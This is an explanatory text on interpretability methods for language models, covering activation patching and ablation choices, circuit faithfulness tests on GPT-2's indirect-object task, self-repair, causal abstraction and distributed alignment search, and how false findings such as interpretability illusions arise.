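Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small once by restoring and once by corrupting, and neither ranking recovered the whole circuit. Ranking by restoring left eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads outside the top 26. Ranking by corrupting, which they say is now the usual choice, put all nine in the top 26 but ranked the four backup heads that most resemble name movers lower, one of them 128th. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

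### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the activation. Researchers can replace it with zero, an average, or the activation from another prompt. The last option is called resample ablation, and it is a form of patching.

Zero is an arbitrary value, so setting an activation to zero can add a signal instead of removing one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 4, and a false statement moves the neuron one unit below it. Setting the neuron to zero moves it four units below, which makes the signal for "false" four times as strong as normal. Ahmad and colleagues describe every ablation as a dose whose size depends on the data, not on the researcher's choice. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but can be far off for a particular pair of statements, and the effect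 of resampling depends on which prompt supplies the activation.

The choice of replacement also affects which part of the behaviour the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their average over prompts with three different names, such as "Alice and Bob … Carol". This average preserves the information that a name should come next but not which name is repeated, while zero ablation removes both.

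Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give a case where the choice of ablation changed which circuit counted as correct. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information in place, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, then marked down three automatic tools, all based on resampling, for missing it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to run the tools, all three tools recovered the circuit perfectly.

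### The output metric and the corrupted prompt

Researchers had no settled conventions for patching when Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the common options. They recommended logit difference over probability as the output metric, partly because, unlike logit difference, probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide components that hurt performance. In their corrupted runs, the model gave the clean prompt's answer an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could lower this by at most 0.03, and their test using probability missed one of the two harmful heads called negative name movers.

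Probabilities also distort the size of effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5%, but one of 27% to 73%. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, but warn that it can give false positives. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the two logits separately and calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run.

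Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. In their 2022 work on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues had added random noise to the vectors for the key words. The alternative is to swap in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effect of patching the middle MLP layers peaked two to five times as high as with swaps. In the indirect-object circuit, noise also seemed to disrupt the mechanism. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended swaps wherever possible.

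The choice of swap matters too, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the prompt "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the recipient's, and its position |
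| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the recipient's, since it still comes second |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything relevant, including the detection of a repeated name |

Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they changed only the last name, but they found all three with almost every technique when they changed the first two names instead.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to prompts for exploration and broad ones for confirming a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that a small change, swapping the two names, made the rankings of heads from restoring and corrupting agree much better, with a correlation of 0.919, but left all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of those heads ranked second when the corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. Close agreement between the two rankings may therefore only mean that the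 prompts were too similar to reveal part of the circuit.

### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, one of their three standards, by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They left the MLPs intact throughout, although the model fails the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit's attention heads perform when the MLPs still work.

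If a model had two identical circuits and either could do the task, a researcher who found only one would still get a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness test is meant to catch this by checking that the circuit and the whole model perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But when they searched for the worst sets one head at a time, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

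Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for other heads they could remove first, so that removing this one would then change the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The researchers also tried a simpler circuit with about half as many heads and no backup heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The other tests more easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

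Miller and colleagues then showed how much the 87% depended on the method by keeping the circuit the same and changing how they measured it.

| Change to the method | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Intervene at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
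| Use more prompts to calculate the averages | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

Measuring connections at the specified positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, and it gave a median score well over 100%.

The order of averaging can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Real scores varied far more, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit does much better or much worse than the model.

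Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they come from the same method, and Miller and colleagues found that seven well-known studies each used a different one. Miller and colleagues don't think one method is right for every purpose. They advise researchers to match the test to the claim, for example by testing connections if the circuit specifies connections, and to describe the procedure exactly.

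Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of attention heads with corrupted ones from prompts with three unrelated names. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has been replaced. The effect of replacing a group of heads therefore depends on which other heads have been replaced.

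### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a large direct effect on the answer. The team suspected that dropout was the cause. This training method switches off random parts of a network, so it favors models that still work when parts are missing.

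McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed one layer's attention output at a time while the model completed factual statements. When they removed a middle layer's output, changes later in the model made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

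Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later changes must have made up the other 0.3. Across several model families, they found that this compensation was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was so large that removing a head improved the prediction.

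Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the vector smaller, so the step scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head would lower the logit to 9.5, but if the rescaling multiplies everything by 1.02, the logit is 9.69. The drop is then 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, and call the figure rough.

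A second source is a later component that normally cancels part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This can be mistaken for the model repairing 0.7 of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, this kind of counterweight, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought it was too noisy to have one. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on only when the signal falls far enough should stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight should change steadily. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of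 the ten heads they could test responded this way, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is already present before any damage. It is weaker evidence for a single cause, because most of it comes from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because they had readable meanings. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to rescaling, well below Rushing and Nanda's figure. But they mostly swapped a signal for its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the final vector as removing a head does, so both results may be right.

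Some of the heads originally identified as backups may not be backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Removing the name movers did change another backup head's effect, from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Because of self-repair, a component that has a small effect when ablated may still play a large role. Rushing and Nanda think this is often manageable when researchers only want to know which heads belong in a circuit, because the important heads usually stand out even after losing most of their measured effect. The heads that compensate are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed. This ranking places a random backup head above a random other head 94%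 of the time, compared with 60% when the name movers are still present. However, the researcher must already know which heads to remove.

### What a patch licenses

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". This is true of claims about the swap's effect, since the researcher made the change and saw the result, but claims about the mechanism need more support.

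| Result | Conclusion it licenses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a component brings back the answer | Its clean activation is enough to do this in the corrupted run | Whether the model needs the component, and whether it computed the information or only passed it on |
| Restoring it changes nothing | Its clean activation is not enough by itself | Whether the model needs it together with something else |
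| Corrupting or ablating it breaks the answer | The answer depends on this activation not taking the replacement value | Whether the component is enough by itself, and whether the replacement did unrelated damage |
| Corrupting or ablating it changes nothing | The model can do without its normal activation when everything else is intact | Whether it normally contributes and something else compensates |

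These conclusions hold only for the prompts tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a chosen population of tests, so a different choice of prompts or components can give a different score. A circuit found on short sentences about two people may not explain how the model picks out a recipient in a long story.

The swap can also put the model into a state that no real input would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that this is common across several kinds of patching, though not always harmful. It also notes that patching only part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) warns that high scores on such tests don't by themselves identify the mechanism.

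*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of results. Restoring the component should bring the behaviour back, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Patching unrelated activations as a control helps rule out general disruption. Because of self-repair, the name movers would fail the ablation test unless the researcher also removed whatever compensates for them.

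Patching alone supports the claim that, on prompts from these 15 templates, giving head 9.9 its clean output while the rest of GPT-2 Small processes three unrelated names raises the logit difference by about 2.6. To say that the head copies the recipient's name, Wang and colleagues also needed its attention patterns and the test of what it outputs when it attends to a name. But the head does not identify the recipient itself, because the S-inhibition heads direct its attention.

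## Causal abstraction and circuit analysis: two ways to support a claim

In their study of the "John and Mary" task, Wang and colleagues started with attention heads and described the whole algorithm only at the end. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Zhengxuan Wu and others in academic language research write down a simple algorithm first, then test whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

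### How the field came to have two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) attributes the divide to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, were already studying the internals of language networks in 2016. They used probes, attention patterns and analyses of single neurons. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

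In the same year, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on image models. He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability in computer vision and were attracting growing scepticism. His approach was new in computer vision, but when his group turned to language models in 2021, other people working on them already had similar aims and methods.

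Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP because they worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some people concerned with AI safety argued against publishing, in case the findings sped up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this community was growing. When its papers reached academic conferences, these researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools and ignoring years of earlier work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the newcomers' answer that detailed mechanistic explanations provided deeper insight into how models behave.

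The complaint had some basis. In his 2022 glossary, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year on how models recall facts, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups, including Geiger's, had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Their evidence of the wider clash is mostly social media posts, which show that some prominent researchers were annoyed but not how many others agreed.

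They also find that the word "mechanistic" often reflects who wrote a paper more than which methods it uses. Under the strictest definition they describe, a mechanistic explanation must give a complete causal path from input to output. Causal-abstraction researchers have argued for this standard, but most early work on circuits doesn't meet it. For example, the usual account of induction heads leaves out how the model detects that text is repeating.

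### Testing an algorithm against a network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes *a* + *b* first and then adds *c*. The high-level causal model has three inputs, one intermediate variable *S* = *a* + *b*, and the output *S* + *c*. The researcher also needs an alignment, which maps each variable to a location in the network. For example, *S* might map to a particular group of neurons in the second layer.

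The test is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the high-level model and in the network.

1. Take a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6.
2. Take a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which *S* is 9.
3. In the high-level model, keep the base input but set *S* to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations of the aligned neurons with those from the source run. The swap counts as a success if the network also outputs 12.

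Repeating this for many pairs gives the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the high-level model agree / all swaps tested

An IIA of 100% means the high-level model correctly predicted the result of every swap. Readers also need to know the score that guessing would give, which is 50% for a task with two equally common answers.

The pair above is a poor test because each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so replacing any two base numbers adds 6 to the answer. A source input whose numbers each differ from the base by a different amount distinguishes the possibilities.

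| What the swapped neurons carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Even with varied pairs, a perfect score can't show that the network has already added *a* and *b*. If the neurons held *a* and *b* separately and a later layer added them, every swap would still give the right answer. A perfect score shows that these neurons carry what the rest of the network needs from *a* and *b*, and that they carry nothing else that affects the output.

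The formal definition of causal abstraction covers more than any experiment can test. It requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states. The map must reach every state of the algorithm, and corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm must have matching effects. In the simplest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets. In practice, researchers swap in only activations that real inputs produce, and test only a sample of those.

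Geiger et al. (2025) extend the theory of causal abstraction to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms. This makes it easier to compare what the methods assume, but a researcher still has to choose the variables.

### Distributed alignment search

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* explains that in early work on causal abstraction, researchers had to guess where each variable was in the network. A wrong guess could make them miss a structure that was there. Guessing that a variable is in a particular group of neurons is especially risky, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also have other functions.

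Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find the alignment by training. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, and DAS looks for a direction *v* in the activations there. With *v* scaled to length 1, the swap is

new activation = base activation + (*v* · source activation − *v* · base activation) *v*

This gives the base activation the source's value along *v* and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Training adjusts only *v*, not the network's weights, to make the network more likely to give the output that the high-level model predicts after each swap. A variable that needs more than one direction can have several, all perpendicular to each other, and a later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many to use.

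In one early test, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of items were alike in the same way, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Geiger and colleagues found that the network followed the obvious algorithm of comparing each pair and then comparing the results. They found this algorithm only in representations spread across neurons, so a search for individual neurons would have missed it. On a simple reasoning task in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same group reported an IIA of about 85%, even on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment.

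DAS removes much of the guesswork, but it also changes what a successful swap means. In ordinary patching, the researcher picks an activation and sees what happens when it is swapped. DAS tries many directions and keeps one that produces the desired answer when swapped, so the result the researcher presents as evidence is the same one used to choose the direction.

### Causal scrubbing

The circuits community developed its own formal test. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, defines a hypothesis about a network as a statement of which activations researchers can replace without changing the network's behaviour. Redwood used the test to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether brackets balance.

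In the adding example, suppose the hypothesis is that a group of neurons carries only *a* + *b*. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can replace these neurons' activations with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the answer should still be 6. The researcher also replaces all activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

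The two tests can disagree because an interchange intervention checks for a particular new answer, whereas causal scrubbing checks that the output doesn't change. Suppose the network always adds an extra 1, so that it outputs 7 for (1, 2, 3). The hypothesis about *a* + *b* would still pass causal scrubbing, because the output stays at 7. The high-level model would fail the interchange test, because the network outputs 13 after the swap instead of 12.

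The useless hypothesis that every activation matters in every detail also passes causal scrubbing, because it allows no replacements. So researchers need a separate reason to prefer a smaller or more specific explanation. An interchange test at least requires them to name a variable and predict what changing it will do.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden values, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and

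output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the signal. The value *h*₁ follows the input but can't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The value *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Patching along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although *h*₃ is still 1. The patch has used the variation in *h*₁ to push *h*₂ to a value that it never takes on a real input, so the new output is misleading evidence that this direction stores the input.

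Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the "John and Mary" task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes whether the recipient's name comes first or second. They searched at the last token, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had not found that MLP to matter much. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and a negative number means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

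| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations can't affect anything later. The learned direction got most of its effect by combining one of these disconnected directions with a nearly dormant one. DAS could find an even stronger direction in the MLP's activations after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

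The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. The direction kept most of its effect without the part that the name-mover heads don't read, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the known circuit. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore presented this result as a success for DAS.

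They found similar directions when they made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why researchers in earlier work could change a fact by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it. An edit can work by creating a new route through the layer, so its success doesn't show where the fact was originally stored.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information. Real inputs cause variation in many directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

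They try to show this with the copying network. Everyone agrees that *h*₃ is a good direction, but part of it is disconnected in the sense used for the MLP. Removing that part changes the vector from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that the test rejects a direction it should accept.

This calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line that contains the remaining vector, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so *h*₃ passes. Rescaling removes the apparent illusion here, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the illusion larger. The illusory direction also passes, because its remaining part lies on the same line. The test can't distinguish good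 directions from bad ones in this example because a network with one output can read only one direction. It can distinguish them in GPT-2 Small, whose MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets about 92% of these prompts right. They treat such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a percentage fall in logit difference can look impressive when little has changed. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer.

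Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a function, so three with this much influence could together reverse the answer. The reply by Wu and colleagues contains evidence for this. When they applied DAS to each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of about 0%. Yet leaving heads 6 and 10 out of the full set lowered the IIA most, and these are two of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position of the name. A low IIA for one component therefore doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

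Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts for training each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return the other fact's answer, and would probably not work for any other pair. This objection doesn't apply to the main experiment, where Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. Neither group thinks the MLP normally gives the model the position of the recipient's name. They still disagree about whether such a direction, if it had a large effect, would be a misleading result or a discovery about what the network could do. The groups overlap slightly, since Geiger is an author of both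 the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

DAS remained usable after the exchange, but a successful swap no longer seemed enough evidence by itself. A researcher also has to test the direction on new examples, remove its disconnected part where possible, and use ordinary circuit analysis to check that earlier components write to it and later ones read it.

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

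The MLP result is also odd because one direction moved the answer by 46.7%, while the whole activation, which includes that direction, moved it by −8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If researchers divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest of the MLP's activation would contribute about −55%.

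DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to select directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess effect disappeared.

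One of their examples is a film review whose writer "cherished" the film. They measured how far each patch moved Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, towards a negative verdict, as a percentage of the effect of switching to a negative review. Patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 gave about 9%, and patching the DAS direction gave 86%. But the direction's effect fell to 9% when they kept all later attention patterns as they were in the original run, because it had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to that word.

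This changes how to read some earlier results. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranked methods on 29 language tasks by the size of their effects, and DAS came first. Its typical score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation, and CausalGym took this as a sign that DAS finds the most causally effective features. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the lead to the training objective and say it doesn't show that DAS locates the variable better.

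They recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of the whole activation at the same place. If the whole activation has no effect, even together with one other part of the sentence, a learned effect there is not evidence that the network uses that place. This check takes little compute, at most five runs of the model for each pair of inputs.

The check measures only the size of an effect. In the copying network, the illusory direction passes because it moves the output from 1 to 5, as far as the whole activation does. The well-supported direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). A larger effect is therefore a reason to examine a direction more closely, but not enough reason to reject it.

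### When the alignment map can be anything

DAS looks for variables that are encoded linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task.

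The two most important assumptions are that every input produces a different activation at every layer, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. A powerful enough map can then recover the original input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The match then provides almost no information about the network, because the map has done the computation.

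Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on several Pythia models, using a version of the "John and Mary" task. Their algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

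Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal reason to trust linear maps more because of this pattern. The IIA for linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task themselves.

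The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA was low, so the perfect scores on random networks seem to depend partly on memorised names. Testing on new names is effective against this kind of failure, but it did not detect the dormant pathway in GPT-2 Small, because that direction still worked on new names.

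They advise deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to think a feature is linear can restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. The same question arose with the non-linear probes for Othello-GPT, and researchers who use probes never settled it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz respond that restricting maps to linear ones is not enough, since a single direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. A simple direction can therefore make the network appear to do more at a particular place than it does, which is a different failure from a complex map computing the algorithm itself.

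### What each tradition asks of a researcher

| | Causal abstraction | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| On day one | Write down an algorithm, name its variables, and make pairs of inputs for which it predicts a particular result | Choose a behaviour, make pairs of prompts, and patch components to see which ones matter |
| What counts as success | A high IIA on new inputs | A small set of components that preserves the behaviour, with a tested role for each |
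| What it can miss | An algorithm that nobody thought of, and which components carry out the steps | A variable spread over many components, or a different algorithm that fits the same evidence |

Othello-GPT shows the risk of starting with the algorithm. A researcher would naturally have chosen variables such as "this square is black". A linear search like DAS would then probably have failed, as the linear probes did, and the failure would not have suggested better variables.

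Working upwards from individual components has the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues identified the heads that carry the position of the recipient's name, but their list doesn't show how those heads represent it together. Wu and colleagues found that heads 6 and 10 together reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of less than 20%, and that nearly all the heads in the layer were needed to reach the full score.

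A good result in either tradition can also fit more than one explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same network, so a high IIA for one algorithm doesn't rule out the others. Researchers need inputs for which the competing explanations predict different results, like the second source input in the adding example.

Lin and Liu find that papers in both traditions usually don't state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and DAS assumes that its search finds real alignments instead of artefacts of the optimisation. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They picked the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is. A second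 audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the people coding it saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

The two approaches work well together. A researcher can explore components until they have a candidate algorithm, write it down, and test it with interchange interventions on new inputs. If DAS finds a variable, the researcher can trace which heads write it and which read it. Makelov and colleagues did this with the direction in the residual stream, which makes their positive result more convincing than a high DAS score alone.

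### Signs of convergence

The causal-abstraction and circuits communities have moved closer since the arguments of 2023. Geiger and Nanda both helped organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and both are authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Potts, a leading causal-abstraction researcher, set out his hopes for the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), ahead of a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He called for deeper theory and more concrete improvements to models. He also wanted the field to depend less on AI safety, because he couldn't yet point to a success there. Many people in the circuits community took up interpretability because of AI safety, so this difference in motivation remains.

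The most practical sign that the two traditions are converging is a shared benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe et al., 2025), which tests methods from both on four tasks and five models. In one track, methods have to find the components and connections that matter most for a task, and they are scored on how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour. In the other, they have to find where a model represents a given variable, and they are scored on whether intervening on that variable changes the behaviour as predicted.

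The best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which estimates the effect of patching each component, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. DAS was best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful units than neurons, but their features did no better than neurons. The comparison with DAS is not quite even, because DAS is trained on examples of the variable it is meant to find, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about which variable will be tested.

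BlackboxNLP, the workshop of the older NLP community, then used the benchmark for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. In the track on variables, methods with non-linear steps improved substantially on earlier results.

Those non-linear gains are hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues showed that a more powerful map can raise the score without revealing more about the network, so it would help to know how the same methods score on networks with random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the methods with patching the whole activation. The benchmark already includes this baseline, but some of its tests require changing one fact about a city, such as its language, without changing the others. Patching the whole activation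 changes all the facts at once, so it is bound to fail those tests, and a method that patches only a learned part of the activation can legitimately score higher.

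## How false findings arise and how to catch them

An interpretability illusion is an explanation that passes a standard test but doesn't describe what the model computes. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 Small was one example. Researchers can also find convincing explanations in untrained networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Activity at some places in the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotional situations, but the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, so testing 10,000 places at p < .001 should produce about ten positive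 results by chance.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interpretability research can go wrong.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance, a small sample or an imperfect search gives the wrong answer to a sound question | Usually |
| Misspecification | None of the explanations that the method can return is right | No |
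| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations pass the test equally well | No |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measurement is correct, but the claim is about something else | No |

### Estimation error

Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a language model. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive or negative. Several principal components, the main directions in which the activations vary, correlated with the reviewers' verdicts. A simple probe also predicted the verdicts better than chance.

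Chance can easily produce correlations like these. Someone who tests 100 directions at the usual threshold of p < .05 should expect about five to pass even if none is related to the verdict. Most of those five would fail on 300 new sentences. The probe's score needs a different explanation, because Méloux and colleagues had already tested it on sentences they didn't use to train it.

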